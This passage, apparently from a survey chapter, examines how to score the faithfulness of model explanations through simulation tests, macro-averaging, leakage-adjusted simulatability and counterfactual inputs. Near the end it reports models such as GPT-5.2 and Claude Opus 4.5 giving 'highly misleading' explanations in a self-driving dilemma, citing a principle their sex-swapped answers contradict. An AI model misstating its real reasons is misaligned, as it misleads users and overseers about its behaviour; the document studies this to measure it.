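Some evaluations include only the cases that the model classified correctly. Madsen and colleagues did this when they tested self-explanations from five Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Their four datasets covered film reviews, two kinds of reading comprehension, and pairs of texts where the model had to say whether one followed from the other.

The reason for this was that the prompt in the film-review test asked for an edit that would give the review the sentiment opposite to its gold label. If a model had misread a positive review as negative, the prompt would ask it to make the review negative. The model could return the text unchanged, classify it as negative again and pass the test. This is a real flaw, but the evaluator could fix it by asking for the opposite of the model's own prediction.

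The flaw also affects only one of the three types of explanation in the study. In the other two, the model listed the words that mattered or blanked them out, and the explanation passed if the model couldn't classify the text without them. That check doesn't depend on whether the original classification was correct, so the study could have kept the wrong predictions for these two types.

This exclusion would delete the bottom row of the cross-table, including all 70 cases where only the target was wrong. The explainer that always argues for its own answer would then have a recovery accuracy of 830 out of 900, or 92%. Self-explanations can't be divided by blind answer, so deleting the errors leaves no mismatched cases.

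Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that several models classified poorly, that discarding their errors makes comparisons harder, and that the remaining cases may be unbalanced between classes. They also tested each model on a different set of cases, because they kept only the ones it got right. Their main finding is that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the type of explanation. This may well hold for mistakes too, but they didn't test it on any.

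### Giving errors equal weight

An evaluator can instead include more errors than the target would normally make. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, did this in a study where people predicted the output of neural networks. In one task, the networks classified film reviews as positive or negative. In the other, they predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks were right 81% to 83% of the time, so participants could have scored well by ignoring the networks and judging each case themselves.

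To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives appeared in equal numbers. A participant who always gave the true label, or always answered "positive", would score 50%.

Algorithms, not language models, produced the explanations. LIME scores the features that mattered, and Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction rarely changes. A third method shows a series of edits that would flip the prediction, a fourth gives a similar known case (a "prototype"), and a fifth combines the others. The participants were 32 undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics, who took 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses in total.

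In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with their labels and the network's predictions, and then predicted the network's output on new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true label and the network's prediction, and then predicted the network's output for an edited version of the input. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with it. Half of the edits left the network's prediction unchanged.

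Before seeing explanations, participants were right 63% of the time on the reviews and 71% on the income records. Only two methods produced statistically significant gains:

- LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11.25 percentage points, with a 95% margin of 8.8 points either way.
- The prototype method raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.53 points, with a margin of 8.6.

These gains may not all be due to the explanations. The paper's main results include 20 comparisons, so about one would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if no method worked. Participants also saw the material again in the second round, which could have helped them a little even without an explanation.

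Balancing the test removes an easy way to score high, but results for the two groups still need to be reported separately. Hase and Bansal's main results combine correct and incorrect predictions, so they don't show in which group the explanations helped. They did report participants' ratings of the explanations by group. On a seven-point scale, explanations of correct predictions averaged 4.44 on the reviews, compared with 4.12 for incorrect ones, and 5.09 on the income records, compared with 4.64. Neither difference was statistically significant.

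Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, extended balancing to language-model simulators and to tasks with up to ten classes. For each dataset and target model, they drew 20 texts that the target had classified correctly and 20 that it had misclassified, spread evenly over the classes. They then split these 40 texts at random into 20 for the simulator to learn from and 20 for the test, so a single test could contain somewhat more or fewer than ten misclassified texts.

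Simulators can still score well on a balanced test without seeing any examples of the target's behaviour. In the 2026 follow-up, Poché and colleagues gave simulators only a description of the task and the names of the classes. The simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets, where always giving the correct answer would score 0.5. Even a simulator that matched all of the target's correct predictions would have to match 40% of the target's errors to reach 0.7, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Evidently the simulators and the targets tend to make the same mistakes.

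A balanced test therefore still needs a baseline without explanations. Hase and colleagues include one in their score by subtracting the simulator's result without the explanation from its result with the explanation.

Researchers have also tried to make the correct answer harder to guess. One version of the *ConSim* experiments replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". But this allows leakage. Poché and colleagues found that an "explanation" that only revealed which class each label stood for outscored every genuine method they compared it with.

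*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a task that people are bad at, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People get about 60% right, while the two target models, a logistic regression and a neural network called BERT, got 88% and 90%. Without explanations, participants correctly predicted the models' outputs 53% and 57% of the time. They would have done about as well by judging the reviews for themselves, since people who are right 60% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the models', will match either model on about 58% of reviews. None of the explanations clearly improved the predictions, so a task that gives people few preconceptions may also give them little basis for predicting the model.

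### Natural and built mismatches

Mistakes that the target makes on ordinary inputs are the most realistic mismatches, but a good model makes few of them. The accuracies that Patil reports for DeepSeek-R1 imply these approximate numbers:

| Dataset | Classes | Cases | Accuracy | Mismatches on the gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 25,000 | 96.5% | 875 |
| AG News articles | 4 | 7,458 | 84.7% | 1,140 |
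| WikiOntology descriptions | 15 | 70,000 | 96.9% | 2,170 |

At the IMDB rate, a sample of 1,000 reviews would contain only about 35 mismatches. Natural errors also tend to occur on difficult or ambiguous inputs, and that difficulty or ambiguity can itself lower explanation scores.

An evaluator can get more mismatched cases by using two target models that disagree about the same input. When there are only two possible answers, one model is right and the other wrong, so each such input supplies both a matched and a mismatched case. The logistic regression and BERT models in Arora and colleagues' study could be used this way, although the study did not do so. Their error rates were 12.2% and 10.2%, respectively. The models would disagree on 2% of reviews if the logistic regression also made every error BERT made, and on 22.4% if their errors never overlapped.

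In the loan example, the evaluator could train a second classifier on data in which a blank telephone box has no connection with default. Suppose this classifier approves the applicant because of her income. A faithful explanation would then cite the blank box for the first classifier's rejection and her income for the second's approval. An explainer that knows only the application and the verdict can't tell what each classifier relied on, so it will write a generic case for each verdict. Because the application is the same both times, its difficulty can't account for a difference between the two scores. Inputs on which the classifiers disagree may not be typical, however, since models are more likely to disagree about borderline cases.

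The evaluator has to change the target itself, not just what the explainer is told about it. If the classifier predicted default but the evaluator tells the explainer that it predicted repayment, no explanation can be faithful, because the classifier never made that prediction. This test measures how readily the explainer will justify whatever it is told.

Yang and colleagues produced some of their training material by giving o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, a randomly chosen wrong answer and asking it to explain the reasoning without stating the answer. Human raters gave these explanations an average of 2.26 out of 4, compared with 3.53 for explanations of the correct answers. A target model's own mistakes are probably easier to defend than random ones, since something in the input usually led to them. An explainer that is unconvincing when it defends a random wrong answer could therefore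 still be convincing when it defends a real error.

### More than two classes, and wrong gold labels

In a task with more than two classes, an explainer that disagrees with a wrong prediction may also be wrong. The cross-table then needs a fifth group, as in this example of a news article about technology.

| Gold label | Target's prediction | Blind answer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sci/Tech | Sci/Tech | Sci/Tech | Both right |
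| Sci/Tech | Sci/Tech | Business | Only the explainer wrong |
| Sci/Tech | Business | Sci/Tech | Only the target wrong |
| Sci/Tech | Business | Business | Same mistake |
| Sci/Tech | Business | World | Different mistakes |

Cases where the target and the explainer make different mistakes are also informative, because neither the correct answer nor the explainer's own answer matches the target's prediction. But a low score is harder to interpret in these cases than in those where only the target was wrong, because the explainer may have misunderstood the article.

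It also helps to record which class the target mistook for which. Errors are often concentrated between similar classes, so a test that balances only right and wrong predictions could draw most of its errors from one such pair. Similar classes can still be useful test material. Poché and colleagues saw the clearest benefit from explanations on sets of easily confused emotions, such as anger, annoyance and neutral, where the answer was hard to guess without help.

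Gold labels are sometimes wrong, and most of the wrong ones end up in the mismatched group. Suppose annotators mislabelled a random 2% of the 1,000 cases in the cross-table. If the target appears right on 900 cases, it is really right on about 917, since 917 × 0.98 + 83 × 0.02 ≈ 900. About 18 of the 100 cases in the mismatched group (917 × 0.02) would then be correct predictions with a wrong label, while only about two of the 900 cases in the matched group would have a wrong label.

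A competent explainer would usually give the true answer in those 18 cases, so it would agree with the target and disagree with the label. Most of the 18 would therefore be among the 30 cases where both models seem to make the same mistake, and few would be among the 70 where only the target is wrong. An evaluator with limited time should recheck the labels of those 30 first.

In lending, the label records what happened, so a reasonable prediction can disagree with an accurate label. If the model predicts that a high-risk applicant will default, but the applicant inherits money and repays, the case counts as a mismatch. Neither problem changes a score that ignores the label, but both affect which group the score goes into. Dividing the cases by the blind answer avoids both problems because it doesn't use gold labels.

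## Why overall accuracy can hide a large gap

Recovery accuracy over all the cases together depends on both the explainer and how often the target model is right. If the target model is accurate enough, an explainer with no information about it can score very well.

### The target's accuracy sets the weights

Suppose there are *N* cases, and a case is matched when the target's prediction equals the gold label. If the target's accuracy is *p*, there are *pN* matched cases and (1 − *p*)*N* mismatched ones. Let *m* be the recovery accuracy on the matched cases and *u* the recovery accuracy on the mismatched ones. The simulator then names *m* × *pN* + *u* × (1 − *p*)*N* predictions correctly, and dividing by *N* gives

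overall accuracy = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *u*.

Overall accuracy is therefore a weighted average of the results for matched and mismatched cases, with the matched group weighted by the target's own accuracy. If the evaluator instead groups the cases by the explainer's blind answer, the matched group's weight is the rate at which the explainer agrees with the target, which was 86% in the earlier cross-table of loan applications.

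A hypothetical loan classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 applications, and three explainers explain its predictions without seeing them. The first always argues for the gold label. The second usually does too, but has learned some of the classifier's mistakes. The third roughly approximates how the classifier works and does equally well whether the classifier is right or wrong.

| Explainer | Matched (900) | Mismatched (100) | Overall | Mean of the two groups |
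|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Second | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 62.5% |
| Third | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The first explainer has the highest overall accuracy and the third has the lowest. But the first would write the same texts for any classifier, so they contain no information about this one. When the classifier is wrong, only the third explainer's texts would usually help a loan officer work out what the classifier predicted. The third ranks last because the correct answer is also the classifier's prediction in 900 of the 1,000 cases, so arguing for it usually works.

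An overall score is little evidence of how well the simulator predicts the target's errors unless it is higher than the target's accuracy, *p*. Even a simulator that names every matched prediction must also name some mismatched ones to score above *p*, so *u* must be at least (overall − *p*) / (1 − *p*). If the target is right 90% of the time, an overall score of 95% means the simulator named at least half of the wrong predictions. If the target is right 98% of the time, the simulator could score 95% without naming any of them.

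A more accurate target makes the problem worse. The next table keeps each explainer's group results fixed and changes only the target's accuracy.

| Target's accuracy | First explainer | Second explainer | Third explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 88.5% | 85% |
| 98% | 98% | 93.7% | 85% |

Overall accuracy ranks the three explainers correctly for the weakest target, but for the strongest it puts the explainer that has no information about the target 13 points ahead of the one that has the most. The formula can also be written as *u* + *p* × (*m* − *u*), so overall accuracy rises with the target's accuracy, *p*, at a rate equal to the gap between the groups, *m* − *u*. A more accurate target therefore raises overall accuracy most for the explainers with the largest gaps.

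This makes it risky to compare overall scores across versions of a model. Suppose the lender replaces its 90% accurate classifier with a 98% accurate one, and the second explainer's accuracy falls from 95% to 93% on matched cases and from 30% to 20% on mismatched ones. Its overall accuracy still rises, from 88.5% to 91.5%.

### Giving the groups equal weight

The simplest remedy is the *macro-average*, the mean of the group results, which here is (*m* + *u*) / 2. The macro-averages of the three explainers are 50%, 62.5% and 85%, which reverses the overall ranking. They don't depend on the target's accuracy as long as the group results stay the same. With 900 matched and 100 mismatched cases, each mismatched case counts nine times as much as a matched one in the macro-average.

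An evaluator can get the same effect by balancing the sample. Hase and Bansal tested people on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so their overall accuracy was a macro-average over the two groups. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar study, balanced because the target classified 93.5% of film reviews correctly. Thirty crowdworkers each studied 40 reviews with highlighted words as explanations, then predicted the target's output on 20 reviews without highlights. Someone who judged every review correctly would have scored 50%. The workers averaged 68% and 69% after studying highlights from two genuine explanation methods, and 75% after studying random highlights, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

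Researchers who evaluate ordinary classifiers face the same problem when some classes are rare. Opitz (2024) explains in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that accuracy depends on how common each class is in a particular dataset, while macro recall, the unweighted mean of the share of each class's cases that the classifier gets right, does not. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) with 100 cases in three classes, the classifier gets 80% right overall but only half of one class, and its macro recall is 74.4%.

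Choosing between accuracy and macro recall can change which system an evaluator picks. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges, which are systems that decide whether a language model's response violates a safety policy. Of 1,000 responses, 83 were violations. Judge A missed 20 of them and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses, while Judge B missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) because most responses were acceptable and it wrongly flagged fewer of them, but Judge A has higher macro recall (81% against 75%).

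Collot and colleagues wanted judges that could rank language models by how often the models misbehave. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing a judge by macro recall found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for choosing by accuracy. The disadvantage of choosing by accuracy more than doubled when violations went from common to very rare. Explanation scores have the same problem as the target model becomes more accurate, because its errors become the rare class.

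Their argument for macro recall also suggests why equal weights make sense for explanations. It uses Youden's *J*, which is a judge's accuracy on one class plus its accuracy on the other, minus 1. The difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by *J*, so a judge with *J* = 0 cannot tell them apart.

The same calculation works for explanations when there are only two possible answers. With the first explainer, the simulator names the gold label in every case, whether the target was right or wrong. With the second, it names the gold label in 95% of cases where the target was right and 70% where the target was wrong, a difference of 25 percentage points. With the third, the figures are 85% and 15%, a difference of 70 points. This difference, *m* + *u* − 1, measures how much the explanations vary with the target's prediction when the correct answer stays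 the same. A macro-average of 50% corresponds to a difference of zero.

A macro-average of 50% no longer has this meaning when there are more than two possible answers. With four options, a simulator that guesses at random scores 25% in each group, so its macro-average is 25%. An explainer that always argues for the gold label still gets 100% in one group and 0% in the other, which averages to 50%. Neither result reflects any knowledge of the target, which is one reason to report a baseline.

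### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

*Leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS), from Hase and colleagues, is the best-known score that averages over groups in this way. It corrects for leakage and for predictions the simulator could have guessed from the input alone.

They trained their simulator, a 220-million-parameter language model called T5-Base, to predict the target's outputs. During training they randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so the simulator learned to predict from either one alone. For each case, it then makes one prediction from the input and explanation together, one from the input alone, and one from the explanation alone.

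The first two predictions determine the explanation's effect on that case, which is +1 if the simulator is right only with the explanation, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. In one example, the target had to decide whether a description of a man of the cloth putting a black substance on another man's forehead implies that some men are at church. The target answered "neutral", and the explanation was "You can not infer they are at church". The simulator predicted the target's answer only when it had this explanation, so the effect is +1. In another example, the question was when people buy more products, the answer was "economic boom", and the explanation was "being able to use", which was one of the wrong options. The simulator predicted the answer from the question alone but not after reading the explanation, so the effect is −1.

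The third prediction sorts the cases. If the simulator can name the target's output from the explanation alone, the explanation is *leaking*, and otherwise it is *non-leaking*. LAS is the macro-average over these two groups:

- LAS₁ is the mean effect over the leaking explanations.
- LAS₀ is the mean effect over the non-leaking explanations.
- LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

Multiplying by 100 gives the score in percentage points. The equal weights matter because most explanations leak. By the simulator's estimate, about 97% of human-written explanations leaked on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and about 85% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. On SNLI, each non-leaking explanation therefore counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one.

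Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of four systems built from T5. In the single-model systems, one model both answers and explains. In the two-stage systems, one model writes explanations and another reads them before answering. Each design has a version that explains from the input alone and a version that explains a given answer. The two-stage version that explains a given answer writes an explanation for every possible answer and then chooses among them. "Accuracy" in the table is the simulator's accuracy when it has both the input and the explanation.

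| Source of explanations | SNLI accuracy | SNLI LAS | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36% | 4.31 | 90.11% | 14.73 |
| Single model, input only | 93.72% | −15.83 | 81.05% | −7.07 |
| Single model, given answer | 99.97% | 4.34 | 92.31% | −1.31 |
| Two-stage, input only | 93.87% | 0.55 | 82.21% | 3.76 |
| Two-stage, given answer | 99.84% | 6.74 | 88.53% | 10.32 |

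The first and third systems have almost the same accuracy on SNLI, but their adjusted scores are 16 points apart. Many of the non-leaking explanations misled the simulator despite an overall accuracy of 93.72%. On CommonsenseQA, the single model that explains a given answer has the highest accuracy, above the human explanations, but its adjusted score is slightly negative while the human score is 14.73.

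The −15.83 is unstable. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything from two other random starting points, the same system scored −5.55 and −4.66. It still came last on both datasets every time, so its low rank is more certain than the size of its deficit. The 4.34 for the other single-model system has a margin of error of 4.12 points. At 99.97% accuracy, the simulator missed only about three of SNLI's 9,824 test cases, so better explanations could hardly have raised the score. Measures of normalised gain account for this by dividing the improvement by the largest improvement possible over the baseline.

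Hase and colleagues also checked the method against human judgement. Three of them took the simulator's place on 600 cases, without seeing the same case in more than one role. Their agreement with T5 was moderate. They agreed about whether an explanation leaked in 468 cases (78%) and about the explanation's effect in 351 (59%). Disagreement about the non-leaking group is a particular problem because that group receives half the weight. Of the 214 explanations that T5 classed as non-leaking, 87 leaked the prediction to the human simulator, so the group may contain many explanations that a person would class as leaking.

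They then asked crowdworkers to rate how well explanations supported the model's answers. The ratings did not follow the LAS scores. They correlated best with whether T5 could predict the answer from the explanation alone, so people tended to prefer explanations that leaked the answer. This shows that ratings can't correct for leakage, but it is a weak argument against LAS because, under Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, human ratings of quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness.

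### Leakage groups are not correctness groups

LAS divides cases by whether the simulator can infer the target's answer from the explanation alone, not by whether that answer was right, so a wrong prediction can fall into either group. The "non-leaking" group includes both explanations that support no particular answer and explanations that argue for an answer the target did not give. An explainer that works from the input alone will tend to produce the second kind when the target makes a mistake. That may be why the single-model system did so badly, but the published results don't separate right predictions from wrong ones, so they can't confirm or rule this out.

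Applying LAS to the three loan explainers shows how much the choice of groups matters. We assume the simulator follows the explanation whenever it has one, and otherwise solves the task correctly. Without explanations, its answers match the model's predictions in all 900 matched cases and none of the 100 mismatched ones.

| Explainer | Leaking cases | Mean effect | Non-leaking cases | Mean effect | LAS |
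|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 885 | +3.4 | 115 | −39.1 | −17.9 |
| Third | 850 | +10.0 | 150 | −90.0 | −40.0 |

LAS ranks the explainers in the same order as overall accuracy, with the one that ignores the classifier first. The third explainer's leaking group contains 765 matched cases, where the simulator was correct without the explanation, and 85 mismatched cases, where it was correct only with it. Those 85 successes raise the group's mean effect by only 10 points because the matched cases outnumber them nine to one, and the same imbalance hides the gap in overall accuracy.

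The non-leaking group introduces another bias. The third explainer's score drops sharply there because it misled the simulator on 135 matched cases that the simulator would otherwise have got right. The first explainer pointed to the wrong prediction on all 100 mismatched cases, but its score doesn't drop because the simulator would have got those wrong anyway.

The example is extreme because a simulator trained on the target's outputs, as T5 was, can learn some of the target's mistakes, so its baseline on mismatched cases will usually be above zero. But with any simulator, an evaluator who wants to know about correctness has to split the cases by whether the target's prediction is correct, and can also split each group by leakage if there are enough cases.

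Subtracting a baseline doesn't solve the weighting problem either, because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their order. In the same example, the simulator's overall accuracy without explanations is 90%, so the overall gains of the three explainers are 0, −1.5 and −5 points, and the third looks the most harmful. Measured by group, the third explainer lowers the simulator's accuracy by 15 points on matched cases but raises it by 85 points on mismatched ones.

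### When nearly every explanation leaks

Critics of LAS have focused on leakage. Pruthi and colleagues point out that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is then empty, and that it can be misleadingly high if all but one leak. With a single non-leaking explanation, LAS₀ is +100, 0 or −100, so that one case can move the final score by up to 100 points.

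In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) took human explanations for a set of yes-or-no questions and added a sentence stating the answer to each. Every explanation then leaked, so LAS was undefined. On ECQA, a collection of human explanations for CommonsenseQA, texts that only stated the answer received a LAS of 50.6 points, compared with 36.5 for the human explanations. Both tests measured support for the datasets' labels rather than for a separate model's predictions, so they don't show how LAS behaves on mismatched cases. The correction is mainly meant to stop an explainer from scoring well by restating the answer, and these results show that it can fail to do so.

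Other results are similar but less dramatic. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) also used ECQA and found that LAS ranked human explanations first but still gave a high score to sentences that only combined the question with its answer. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) generated explanations for a version of SNLI with pictures. Explanations written from the label alone scored 6.8 points, while those written from the label, the picture and the sentence scored 4.7. A difference of two points could be noise, but a good measure should clearly favour the explanations written from all three.

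Hase and colleagues also tested whether two groups are too crude a division. They used the simulator's estimated probabilities to split the cases into as many as 100 levels of leakage, and the scores typically changed by less than a point. This suggests that the scores depend little on where they drew the line between leaking and non-leaking, but using more levels doesn't solve the problem of having almost no explanations on one side of it.

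Pruthi and colleagues avoid the problem by providing explanations only during training. They train a "student" model to imitate the target, then measure how often it agrees with the target on new inputs without explanations. An explanation that merely encodes the answer therefore doesn't help the student. On film reviews, one student trained on 2,000 examples agreed with the target 92.6% of the time when trained without explanations and 95.2% when trained with highlights taken from the target's attention weights, which show how much weight it gave each word. Highlights that only encoded the prediction reduced agreement to 88.3%.

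The target was right on 93.5% of reviews. If that also holds for the reviews in the student's test, the weighting formula implies that the student with 95.2% matched at least 26% of the target's errors, since (95.2 − 93.5) / 6.5 ≈ 0.26. The student with 92.6% need not have matched any. The result is good evidence that the highlights conveyed something, but the overall figures can't show whether the highlights helped mainly on the target's right predictions or on its wrong ones.

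This test also cannot directly replace one in which the simulator reads the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares the two approaches. For explanations that put feature scores into template sentences, improvements under one approach were weakly or negatively correlated with improvements under the other. An explanation may help a reader with the case at hand without teaching a student anything general about the target.

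### Reporting the groups separately

Critics of macro-averaging usually object that it lets a tiny group dominate. If a target is right on 990 of 1,000 cases, each of the ten mismatched cases moves the macro-average by 5 percentage points, while each matched case moves it by about 0.05. Collot and colleagues concede that rare classes with few or unreliable labels can make the average volatile, and that some tasks may call for different weights.

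Unreliable labels are a particular danger because they can inflate the macro-average. In the earlier example, they accounted for about 18 of the target's 100 apparent errors. An explainer that always supports the true answer would agree with the target in those 18 cases, so it would appear to explain 18% of the target's errors. Its macro-average would rise from 50% to about 59%, even though it used no information about the target.

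A macro-average can also hide a gap. An explainer that scores 100% in one group and 25% in the other has the same macro-average as one that scores 62.5% in both. Opitz discusses an alternative, the geometric mean, which gives more weight to the lowest result. The three loan explainers would score 0%, 53% and 85% on this measure. But any single number loses information, and Opitz recommends reporting several metrics, including the result for each class when there are few classes.

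A report on explanations should give the recovery accuracy for each group, the number of cases in it, the gap between the groups, and the simulator's accuracy in each group without explanations. For the second loan explainer, recovery accuracy was 95% on 900 matched cases and 30% on 100 mismatched ones, a gap of 65 points. Without explanations, the simulator's accuracy was 100% on matched cases and 0% on mismatched ones. A reader could see that the explanations lowered the simulator's accuracy by 5 points when the classifier was right and raised it by 30 points when the classifier was wrong. Each group's accuracy also needs a confidence interval, which will be wider for the smaller group.

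The report needs all of these figures. A gap of zero is not a good result if the explainer scores 10% in both groups, and a score of 30% on mismatched cases means little if the simulator could have reached 28% without the explanation. The report should also state which groups any macro-average covers, since the term could refer to an average over classes, leakage groups, or right and wrong predictions. Opitz reviewed 42 recent language-processing competitions and found that fewer than a quarter of the organisers' papers gave a formula for their measure.

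Overall accuracy is still the right figure for some purposes. A lender may want to know how often its staff can tell from an explanation what the classifier predicted, so common cases should count for more. But the lender can calculate this from the two group results and its classifier's accuracy, whereas nobody can recover the group results from the overall figure.

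## Testing explanations on changed inputs

An explanation of one prediction usually implies something about others, so an evaluator can check it by changing the input and running the target model again. The simulator already knows the original prediction, so an explanation that only reveals that prediction does little to help it predict the new one.

### Running the test

The usual procedure has five steps:

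1. Run the target model on an input and record its prediction and the explanation.
2. Make a changed version of the input (a *counterfactual input*).
3. Show a simulator the original input, the original prediction and the changed input, and ask it to predict the target's new output.
4. Ask again, this time with the explanation.
5. Run the target on the changed input and mark both of the simulator's answers against the result.

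The unfaithful explanation of the loan rejection got full marks in a recovery test, but it fails this test on both earlier edits. When the evaluator removes the stated reasons, the simulator will probably predict repayment, but the classifier still predicts default. When the evaluator fills in only the telephone number, the simulator will probably predict default, but the classifier predicts repayment.

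The first edit left the classifier's output unchanged and the second changed it. Grouping edits this way gives another form of matched and mismatched cases, with the target's original prediction as the reference answer. If only 100 of 1,000 edits change the output, a simulator can score 90% by always guessing "unchanged". This shortcut works because most cases are matched, just as always arguing for the gold label scored well when the target was accurate. An evaluator should therefore report the score from always guessing "unchanged" and the simulator's accuracy in each group.

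*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* asked participants how they had predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question. Many had assumed that the answer would not change when the follow-up was nearly the same as the original question. Across the paper's seven kinds of follow-up question, the model's answer changed in 35% to 53% of cases, so always guessing "unchanged" would be right 47% to 65% of the time.

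The choice of edits also affects what the test measures. Mayne and colleagues discuss an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the simulator needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't give. Edits that insert random words may instead produce inputs unlike any the target model would normally receive.

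### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models with five simulators, using pairs of real records to avoid artificial edits. Six of their datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. Each changed input is another record from the same dataset that differs from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. A seventh dataset contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. They took 1,000 pairs from each of the seven.

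The study's measure, *normalised simulatability gain*, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a simulator is right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the explanations have closed 5 of the 20 points between it and perfect prediction, a gain of 25%. A negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse. The measure becomes unstable when the baseline is high, since a rise from 98% to 98.5% is also a gain of 25%. Perfect prediction may also be impossible, because a target can answer the same question differently on different runs.

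The table shows five of the 18 models included in the overall range of 11% to 37%. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Target model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
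| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The gain varied widely between subjects. Across all the models, it was 43% on diabetes and only 6% on the car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30% on the dilemmas, so a simulator would have predicted its answers better without its explanations.

In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on and explained that a car should not actively redirect harm. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. Mayne and colleagues call explanations like these "highly misleading" (earlier called "egregious"). The table's last column shows this category.

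That label is slightly too strong because the definition has no baseline. It counts every case in which all five simulators were wrong when given the explanation, including cases they would have got wrong without it. Some of those explanations may have been merely unhelpful.

### Where the gain comes from

A single gain figure can hide opposite effects in the two groups. Here is one way to get from 80% to 85% on 1,000 pairs:

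| | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Output unchanged (800) | 680 (85%) | 760 (95%) |
| Output changed (200) | 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) |
| All (1,000) | 800 (80%) | 850 (85%) |

The gain is 25%, but the explanations made the simulator worse at predicting when the target's output would change. They mostly made it predict the original answer more often.

Something similar may have happened in the 18-model study by Mayne and colleagues, which reports how often each simulator predicted a change when the target's answer had stayed the same. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, explanations cut the rate of these false alarms from 35.4% to 18.2%. Its accuracy on unchanged cases therefore rose by 17.2 points, while its overall accuracy rose by only 10.9 points, from 66.9% to 77.8%.

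Those figures imply that the explanations helped this simulator on changed cases only if the targets changed their answers in more than about 37% of pairs. If the true share was 25%, the simulator's accuracy on changed cases fell from about 74% to 66%. Even if half of the answers changed, about four-fifths of the overall improvement came from the unchanged cases. For the other four simulators, the threshold for any improvement on changed cases ranges from about 11% to 35%.

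Mayne and colleagues interpret the drop in false alarms as explanations correcting a bias in the simulators. That is a fair description, but a one-sided argument for the original answer might correct the same bias without describing the target.

The false alarms may also be related to wrong predictions. The targets averaged only 39% to 68% accuracy on the six datasets with gold labels. A simulator that answered each new record itself would often disagree with the target's original answer, and so would appear to predict a change. If this explains the false alarms, they should be concentrated where the original answer was wrong. Splitting the pairs by whether the original answer matched the gold label would test this, and the targets made enough errors for the comparison.

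The smallest Qwen model almost always gave the same answer within a dataset, so always guessing "unchanged" would probably have beaten the simulators' 65.7% without explanations and their 69.5% with them. The report should therefore include the score for that guess.

The targets also rated their confidence, and the results suggest that more useful explanations may not accompany more accurate answers. Explanations added 11.9 points to the simulators' accuracy when confidence was high and 4.5 when it was low, yet the low-confidence answers were right more often (68% against 57%). Smaller models gave many of the low ratings, however, so this comparison mixes differences between cases with differences between models.

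### Explanations from other models as a control

If any sensible argument for the original answer helps a simulator, an explanation from an unrelated model should help as much as the target's own. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced the target's explanations with ones from a different model family. They excluded simulators related to the model that wrote the explanation. The table gives the average gain for the top three models in each family.

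| Target's family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The differences are statistically significant in every family, but around nine-tenths of the gain survived the swap.

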